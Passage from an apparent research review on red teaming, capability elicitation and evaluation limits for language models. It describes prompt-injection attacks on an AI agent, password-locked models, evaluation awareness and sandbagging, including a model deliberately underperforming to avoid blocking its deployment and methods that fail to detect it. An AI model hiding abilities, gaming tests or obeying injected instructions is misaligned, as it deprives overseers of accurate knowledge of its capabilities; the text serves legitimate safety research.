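Software evaluators can also miss outputs they have no category for, and none has a category for a capability that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of the eight evaluators, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation.

Requiring reviewers to agree can remove the surprising findings a red team is looking for. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers has an independent 40% chance of seeing the importance of an unfamiliar output. If the team keeps only outputs that at least two reviewers flag, it keeps 35% of these important outputs. If one flag is enough, it keeps 78%, but it also gets more false alarms. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of flagging an unimportant output, the team keeps about 0.7% of unimportant outputs under the majority rule and about 14% under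 the single-flag rule. A team measuring a known problem should probably use the majority rule, while a team looking for unknown capabilities would do better to keep every flagged output and spend time on follow-up tests.

Reviewers in these studies judged whether an output was harmful or whether an attack had worked, not whether the output showed a new capability, so the studies are only indirect evidence on how well people recognise new capabilities. But reviewers would probably not agree more about new capabilities than about harm, because people have far more practice at recognising a harmful answer than an ability no model had before.

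### Automated red teaming and its habits

Automated red teaming replaces some of the people with a loop in which a generator writes an attack, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response. The generator then uses the score to revise the attack. Some systems also train the generator to produce high-scoring attacks more often. The loop can run many thousands of times, more than any human team could manage.

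The feedback that makes the loop effective also makes it repetitive. Suppose one familiar kind of attack works 60% of the time, while untried kinds work 5% of the time on average. A generator rewarded only for success will drift towards the familiar kind, even if one of the untried kinds would eventually have worked better. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies, or else produce a range of new attacks that don't work.

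OpenAI's remedy, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), splits the job in two. First, a language model brainstorms many specific goals, each with its own criterion for success. To look for illicit advice, for instance, it might propose getting the target to explain how to steal a car. Then a second model learns to attack, with a reward that in outline is

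reward = success at the given goal + weight × difference from past attempts.

The second term rewards the attacker for trying something new, and the first keeps those attempts useful. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), novelty rewards based on past attempts encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on.

The brainstormed goals are more varied than a short list written by hand, but they are still a list, and the judge checks each answer only against the goal that prompted it. If a target refused to explain car theft but showed an unexpected skill at something else in the same answer, the judge would give it no credit under the car theft criterion.

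The most powerful published system of this kind is OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other, using about as much computing power as it uses for some of its largest post-training runs. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material, such as a web page or an email, that an AI agent reads while working. The attacker earned reward when a defender did something it shouldn't, and the defender earned reward for resisting and finishing its task.

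In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust to different things, it learned to look for the weaknesses of whichever defender it faced. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, an attack that had beaten one did not always work on the other eight. Training against many defenders is probably a better way to get varied attacks than giving a bonus for unusual ones, because an old attack stops working once a defender has learned to resist it.

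GPT-Red also succeeded in more scenarios from a 2025 competition than the human red teamers who took part. Wallace and colleagues add that this does not make it better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not explore. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, it is weak at attacks that need a long exchange with the target, and people still find attacks that it misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and has it work out the variations. It seems sensible to have people supply more of the new ideas in this way.

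### New attacks and new capabilities

GPT-Red found a type of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, and a separate team came up with a very similar one at around the same time. But a new attack does not necessarily involve a new ability, as with the visual synonyms that got past DALL-E's safeguards.

One of GPT-Red's targets was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got it to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new product to sell at a loss and cancel a customer's order. Changing prices and ordering stock were already part of the agent's job. The attack changed whose instructions the agent followed but revealed nothing new about what it could do. Red teams can check whether a target would do the same thing for an authorised user who asked, with any refusals switched off. If the developer already knew that it would, the red team has found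 a new attack rather than a new capability.

An attack can still uncover a capability if refusals were hiding it. When a model refuses every question about a dangerous subject, testers have little idea how well it could answer, and an attack that gets past the refusals may produce better answers than anyone expected. As with GPT-4 and Base64, testers would need to test earlier models equally thoroughly to tell whether the capability is new.

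GPT-Red's training also favours finding attacks over finding capabilities. For each attempt, the training system chooses a goal and a place where the attacker may insert text, and it gives no reward to attacks that break the rules. This keeps the results realistic, since a real attacker can edit an email but usually can't rewrite the target's tools. It also means the attacker learns nothing from a surprising route outside the threat model.

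The clearest finding about capability in this work is that GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI built GPT-Red, wrote attacks about as successful as those of the human red teamers. It did so without GPT-Red's special training or a chance to practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues learned this by using GPT-5.5 as a red teamer, and would not have learned it by attacking the model.

### Letting a model propose the tasks

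Searching for capabilities directly requires a generator that writes tasks instead of attacks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces one. The paper calls the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject, and one model can fill both roles.

The method keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks its proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject performs. A filter then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal if it is not "interestingly new" compared with them. Finally,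 the subject attempts the tasks several times. The method records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it fails consistently.

A weakness of the forecasting methods is that someone must name a task and supply a way of scoring it, whereas Automated Capability Discovery supplies both. With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but in another task it could not carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

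The 1,330 tasks represent fewer than 1,330 capabilities, because the model failed some of them and many exercise overlapping skills. They also don't show emergence, because the search has no record of what earlier models could do. Lu and colleagues made a partial comparison by running all the tasks on Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. It did far worse on tasks with many steps, but the gap was smaller for creative writing. Rerunning a whole archive on a developer's previous model would be an inexpensive way to find out which tasks only the new model can do.

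The results also depend on which tasks the scientist model can propose. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as scientist with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the search found 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. These included most of the kinds of task that GPT-4o had found, along with stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Since the subject was the same, GPT-4o's own search had missed many tasks that it could have attempted. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists together. This should help, but models trained on similar text may well miss the same tasks.

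When the search ended, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposed tasks were still passing the novelty filter, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. However, the filter measures how different the tasks look to a language model, and two tasks can look different while testing the same skill.

The last limit is what the judge can recognise. A program can check tasks with one correct answer, but open-ended tasks need a language model as judge. People surveyed considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores matched their judgements with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that people confirmed with the share of real successes that the judge caught, and its maximum is 1. The judge erred more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, where an unexpected capability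 would be most important.

One example Lu and colleagues chose to illustrate surprisingly good spatial reasoning shows how hard it can be to judge a model's answer. The task describes a solid object from the front, the side and above and asks what it is. On the plainest reading, the front view has a square four units high under a triangle three units high, for a total height of seven, but the side view gives a total height of five, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered with a pyramid and did not mention the conflict. Because it is unclear what a correct answer would be, it is hard to say that this one demonstrates a capability.

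Lu and colleagues tested only single exchanges in text, and they told the scientist model not to use the internet or the file system. Their search therefore could not find abilities that depend on tools or long projects, including many dangerous ones. They recommend using the method alongside existing safety tests. It looks valuable for that purpose, especially with scientist models stronger than those of 2024, but none of the published examples is a dangerous capability that human testers had missed.

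### Criticisms of what red teams look at

Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and concluded that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea" covering many ways of reducing harm. But they argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning precautions that reassure people without making them safer. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

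Ahmad and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that red teaming alone is not enough. The criticism is fair when a company presents a red teaming exercise as proof of safety. It applies less to the modest claim that red teaming sometimes finds unexpected capabilities. The question bank would make exercises easier to compare, but answering more questions beforehand does not by itself reveal a capability that nobody has thought of. Organisers would still have to leave time for open exploration.

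Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that current red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks behaviour that emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams to examine every stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement, and to study how agents work with people, tools and other agents. For example, CSET points out that how much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model and the network they attack. Testers with only the model may be able to imitate the hacker's skill and use of the model, but not the network.

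This objection is strong where capabilities depend on tools or on several models working together. It is less accurate as a description of all current practice, since Microsoft tested Bing Chat as a product and OpenAI lists tool use as an area for its red teamers. The more serious reply concerns the amount of testing required. Ten tools give 45 possible pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, before counting different users or other models, so a team still has to choose what to test.

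Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposals assume cybersecurity methods will transfer to AI, which may not be true of systems that behave probabilistically, and that the software to track risks across components still has to be developed. They offer no trial in which the wider approach found more than the narrow one. CSET suggests widening the search with fewer resources by releasing a system to a small group of users first, as software companies do with beta versions. Ordinary users will try combinations that no one planned, although somebody still has to notice what they find.

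### What developers promise and what the EU asks

Developers' formal commitments largely omit open-ended testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria covers whether the company commits to looking for unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming. On this group, all 12 scored between 0% (the framework does not mention the subject) and 10% (it barely acknowledges it). None describes a process for finding new kinds of risk, although Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks".

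These scores measure what companies commit to in their frameworks, not what they do. OpenAI has described giving testers free rein in exploratory campaigns, and Anthropic ran open-ended red teaming in 2022, but neither counts unless the company's framework includes a commitment to it. Stelling and colleagues also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, when a release is late, a company can easily drop a practice it has not committed to. The companies also scored 10% or less on using red teamers' discoveries to update their risk models, so a surprise in one campaign may not change what testers look for in the next.

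California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep these promises but also to promise little. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves less to the developer. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The code also asks them to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities and emergent properties. A regulator can check whether a company ran such tests, but it is much harder to check whether they were any good unless someone has deliberately trained a capability into a model for the testers to find.

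## Why a model may not show a capability when tested

Even when testers have chosen the right subject and know what to look for, a model may fail at something it can do. The testers may have used weak methods, such as a poor prompt or too small a computing budget. The model may have behaved differently because of signs that it was being tested. Or it may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

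These causes need different remedies. A better prompt can fix a failure caused by a poor prompt, but a sandbagging model may answer the better prompt wrongly too. The evidence for them also differs. People have often got much better results from existing models by changing their methods, while nearly all the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to sandbag, or gave a reason to.

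### Better prompts and tools for the same model

Chain-of-thought prompting at first relied on a few examples with every step written out. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that they could get much of the benefit without the examples. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer.

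The main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to outside programmers. Its score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and its score on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Nobody had retrained the model, so it already had the ability. The usual way of helping a model was to show it problems with answers but no worked steps, and eight such examples raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8%.

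The step-by-step sentence barely changed scores on two easier arithmetic sets and slightly lowered the score on a common-sense test. Some of the low scores had little to do with reasoning. In one test, the model had to decide whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or had not flipped it. Guessing would give about 50%, but the model scored 12.8%. It scored 53.8% when the researchers requested the answer with a plain "The answer is" instead of their original wording. With the step-by-step sentence, it scored about 90% under either wording. A tester who saw only the 12.8% would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

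Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much techniques like this are worth. They surveyed improvements that developers can make after pretraining, including better prompts, tools, programs that turn a model into an agent, and ways of choosing the best of many answers. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain,

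CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is the amount a developer would need to train an equally good model without the technique. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those tests the tools were worth a factor of more than 20.

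Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would, and some by as much as more than 20 times. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. They ran no experiments and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains on others. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction following by as much as more than 3,900 times the compute would, but did not improve its results on many other language tests.

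Even so, a factor of five is more than the factor of about four that Snell and colleagues' forecasts could reach. On some tasks, an outside programmer with one good technique could improve a released model by more than such a forecast would cover. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. That seems sensible, but it is hard to decide how large the buffer should be when nobody knows how much the next technique will add.

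### Stopping the test too early

A model can also fail because the test ends before it has finished. Recent models work on hard problems by reasoning at length, running programs and correcting their mistakes, but testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team works mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. They let each model submit answers repeatedly and had it summarise its earlier work when a run grew long so that it could continue.

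| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
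| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is imprecise. The researchers used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half more problems solved per model, and it varied widely between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped, even though the usual budget is tiny. AISI suggests that models gain most where they can check their own work, for instance by running code.

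The results also depend on how McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs. They counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the ability being tested. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but someone following bad medical advice may not find out for months that it was bad.

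The evidence is strongest for hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models failed about 8% of its tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further improvement took twice as many extra tokens as the last. But a run at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, which would deter few attackers. Testers pay more because they need to run many tasks several times each.

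AISI also estimated how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate drops to 80%. For the best recent models, the estimate was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could seriously underestimate its model.

Larger budgets do not always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, even though the model had hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a benchmark of defensive work the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the key clue.

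Evaluators can test a model at several token budgets and check whether its score is still rising at the largest. If it is, the score is only a lower bound. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that other tools or a different way of using the tokens might still raise it. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a team that keeps the budget it used for the previous model may miss the abilities that are new.

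### Hiding an ability on purpose

A case like "Let's think step by step" is discovered only when somebody finds a better method. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain, so the known ones can't show how often a method fails to reveal an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by studying abilities that the researchers had hidden themselves. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could then measure a model's real ability with the password and see how much of it a method recovered without the password.

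Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, explain errors in code and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then fine-tuned them on examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred. They think MMLU may have needed more because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

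Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, and in some cases unlocked abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

Poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, were less effective. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well short of their real ability, even with more examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested some of Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their result makes it harder to conclude from such a test that the newer model lacks an ability.

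Testers who have no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can try reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and they train it on its best attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that its attempts rarely included a correct solution to learn from.

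In one version of the method, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts. If a locked model is right 1% of the time, a round produces about six correct answers to train on. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds produce none.

Other studies have since used locked models to study elicitation, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem harder by training models to copy a weaker model's answers very closely. Prompting did not reliably reveal what these models could do. The testers tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, some apparently unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. With these prompts, one locked model improved less than some ordinary models did.

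Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task recovered the full performance of every locked model. Demonstrations of other tasks helped when a model was locked on every task, but not when it was locked on only one. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of their lost performance.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new ability, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that the ability was already there. On a set of hacking exercises, the password raised one locked model's score by 13 points, while a single demonstration raised it by about 35. In a noughts and crosses test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Whether the ability was already there matters less to a developer deciding whether to release a model that others can fine-tune, because those users could produce the same gain.

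These results probably overstate how easy it is to unlock abilities that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the abilities easier to unlock. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Natural abilities might also depend on something more complicated in the context than a password.

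### Why fine-tuning needs a known good answer

Supervised fine-tuning requires at least one good demonstration, and reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones. These are easy to get for a familiar task. Taylor and colleagues, for example, used transcripts in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, had solved the problem. But if a new model can do something that no person or earlier model can do, nobody can write the demonstration. Greenblatt and colleagues name this as a main limit of their method.

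Some new abilities would be easier to draw out through training than others. If a model could find a type of software flaw that specialists do not know about, testers could not write an example, but they could run the model's proposed attacks and reward those that worked. Predicting the properties of new materials would be harder to draw out, because each answer might need a laboratory experiment to check it, and reinforcement learning can require thousands of answers.

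One possible workaround is to fine-tune on problems that people can solve and hope that harder abilities appear as well. In Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics tests, demonstrations at one level of difficulty unlocked the other levels. However, people already knew the answers to all those problems. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on other tasks did not bring out an ability that a model was hiding selectively.

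Open-ended red teaming could supply the missing example, because the transcript of one surprising success can serve as a demonstration. Fine-tuning on it might then turn a very rare success into a reliable one that testers can measure. Someone still has to see the first success, so fine-tuning is better at showing how strong a suspected ability is than at finding one that nobody suspects.

### Signs of a test

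A model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. In July 2026 OpenAI published an experiment on this with GPT-5.2 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The experiment compared transcripts of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with those of traditional evaluations. The evaluations included capability tests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and alignment tests, which check whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance.

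They used three measures:

- **Evaluation detection:** a separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole transcript and decides whether it comes from ordinary use or from an evaluation.
- **Verbalised awareness:** a monitoring program checks whether the model that produced the transcript wrote in its reasoning that someone was evaluating it.
- **Metagaming:** another monitor looks for reasoning about the oversight process.

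| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Verbalised awareness | 1.20–26.80% in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detection figures show that the tests contain signs GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but the model taking the test may not have noticed them. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, which did not take the tests itself, each complete transcript and asked directly whether it was an evaluation. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Even a model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, since it can identify an exam question and still answer it as well as it can.

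The other two measures concern the model that took the test, but they mostly provide evidence about propensities. The monitor detected no verbalised awareness in the capability tests. The highest rates of metagaming, about 62% to 76%, were also in alignment tests. The monitors more often judged that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions in these tests than in realistic simulations of ordinary use. They based this judgement on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what it would have done otherwise.

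In those simulations, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a real conversation and had it write the next reply. The rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues developed the method mainly to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. It is less suited to finding rare capabilities, because few ordinary users ask for the things a red team worries about, and a conversation full of unusual requests looks more like a test.

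To find out whether signs of a test change behaviour, researchers have to add or remove them while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The measured bias fell in almost all of them. This is good evidence that a sign of a test can change a propensity, but it does not show that such a sign can hide a capability. A model might even try harder in a test. Red teams could run the same comparison on capability tasks, measuring success rates instead of bias.

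Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers and found that all of them distinguished evaluation from ordinary use in at least some layers. A model can carry this information without writing it down or acting on it. Testers may also not see everything a model writes, because companies often release only summaries of its reasoning. *Value Leakage* found more signs of evaluation awareness in the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 than in the summaries.

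### Sandbagging

The simplest way to make a model sandbag is to instruct it to, as Van der Weij and colleagues did in 2024. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told a model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it then got questions wrong that it answered readily under other instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. A normal score on ordinary benchmarks therefore does not rule out sandbagging on those tests.

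This shows that models can sandbag, but it is little evidence of how likely they are to do so without instructions. The same is true of models that researchers train to underperform, such as password-locked ones. However, a developer who wants to deceive an outside tester could realistically train a model this way, and in a blind trial by Taylor and colleagues, testers could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer might also train a model to underperform by accident, for example if an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hides it.

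*Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nobody had instructed it to give wrong answers, so this is stronger evidence of a propensity to underperform deliberately than van der Weij and colleagues' experiment. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

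*Propensities Please* (October 2026) uses a set-up closer to direct instruction. The prompt gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, tells it that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevent this, and concludes that it should secretly do badly. In the dangerous-capability condition, a note before each question says that one more correct answer would trigger those changes. Underperformance here would show that a model can follow the instruction at the right moment, but not that it would have come up with the plan itself.

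There is much less evidence that models underperform spontaneously, meaning without anyone having trained them to, told them to or set up an incentive. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues as showing "spontaneous scheming behaviours" that include strategic underperformance, but Taylor and colleagues describe the scheming in the same work as taking place in "crafted scenarios". A model that sandbags when a researcher has set up a conflict might also do so when a conflict arises naturally, but these experiments don't show whether that has happened, or how often.

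There is also no dependable way to recognise sandbagging from answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 5 would suggest that they know the answers and are avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. In one case, Llama-3-8B chose option E or F about 58% of the time. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, this gives roughly the same score as guessing, so the method doesn't detect the underperformance. A team could instead check whether a model favours certain positions, but this is only possible in multiple-choice tests and might miss a model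 that imitates a weaker one.

Sandbagging is hardest to detect when the capability is new. *Propensities Please* notes that testers have to measure underperformance against the model's true ability, which they may not know. Developers will notice if a model suddenly does badly at school mathematics, because earlier models did well, but they expect a model to fail at something no earlier model could do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training models on the test tasks, but a new ability may have no correct demonstrations to train on.

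## What can be concluded when testing finds nothing

A weak prompt, a small token budget or a sandbagging model can each cause a test to miss a capability that exists. Testers can quantify part of this uncertainty, but their estimates apply only to attempts like the ones they made.

### One success and many failures

If a model fails a hundred times to break into a realistic copy of a company's network, testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budgets they used. A single success would show that it can break in, even if every later attempt failed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

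GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Naptime project then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating 5% as the model's limit would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of 20.

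Testers also need to check successes, because a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and it may have seen the question during training. Once testers have ruled out both, one success is enough to show that the model can do that task.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. It is still some evidence, and how much depends on the method's sensitivity, the share of capabilities really present that it finds. If q is the chance, before testing, that the model has the capability, and s is the sensitivity, then

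P(present, given that testers found nothing) = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q).

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a novel capability. If testing has a sensitivity of 0.3, meaning a 30% chance of finding the capability if it is there, finding nothing lowers the developer's estimate only to about 15%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it falls to about 2%. But nobody knows how sensitive a red team is to capabilities that no one has seen before.

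When the concern is human misuse, testers only have to draw out more of a model's capabilities than attackers can, and a developer can help by giving them a version without refusals and letting them fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameters) or the developer publishes them. They also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would overlook important threats or draw out too little of what models could do. AISI found that models solved some hacking tasks only when given 50 million tokens, which suggests that drawing out too little is still a problem.

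### How rare a behaviour can be and still escape

Suppose that each test has the same chance p of showing a behaviour, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

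p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a behavior never appears in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, or about 1% after 300 tests. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of sets of 300 tests would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before testing.

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 queries, a developer that runs 10,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.99999^10,000 is about 0.905). If users then send the model 10 million queries, the developer should expect the behaviour about 100 times. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.03% after 10,000 clean tests, or 3,000 occurrences in 10 million queries. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take 300,000 clean tests. Lowering it to one occurrence in 10 million queries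 would take 30 million clean tests, three times the number of user queries.

Even these figures assume the tests are independent. If a team makes 10,000 prompts by varying 100 templates, and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run only 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The figures also assume testers recognise the behaviour every time. If their scoring program detects only half of the real cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

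Another reason the rule fits red teaming badly is that testers choose prompts because they are unusual. A thousand failed attacks by specialists are probably more reassuring than a thousand ordinary conversations, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how much more, because it bounds the rate only for prompts drawn in the same way as those tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the related question of when attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety at all.

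### What aircraft software showed about testing

Engineers met these limits long before there were language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that software met the standard for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and considered an observer with no prior opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should believe that

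P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion clean hours, the observer must first see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years. The same formula gives a developer with 10,000 clean queries about a 0.1% chance that the next 10 million will all be clean.

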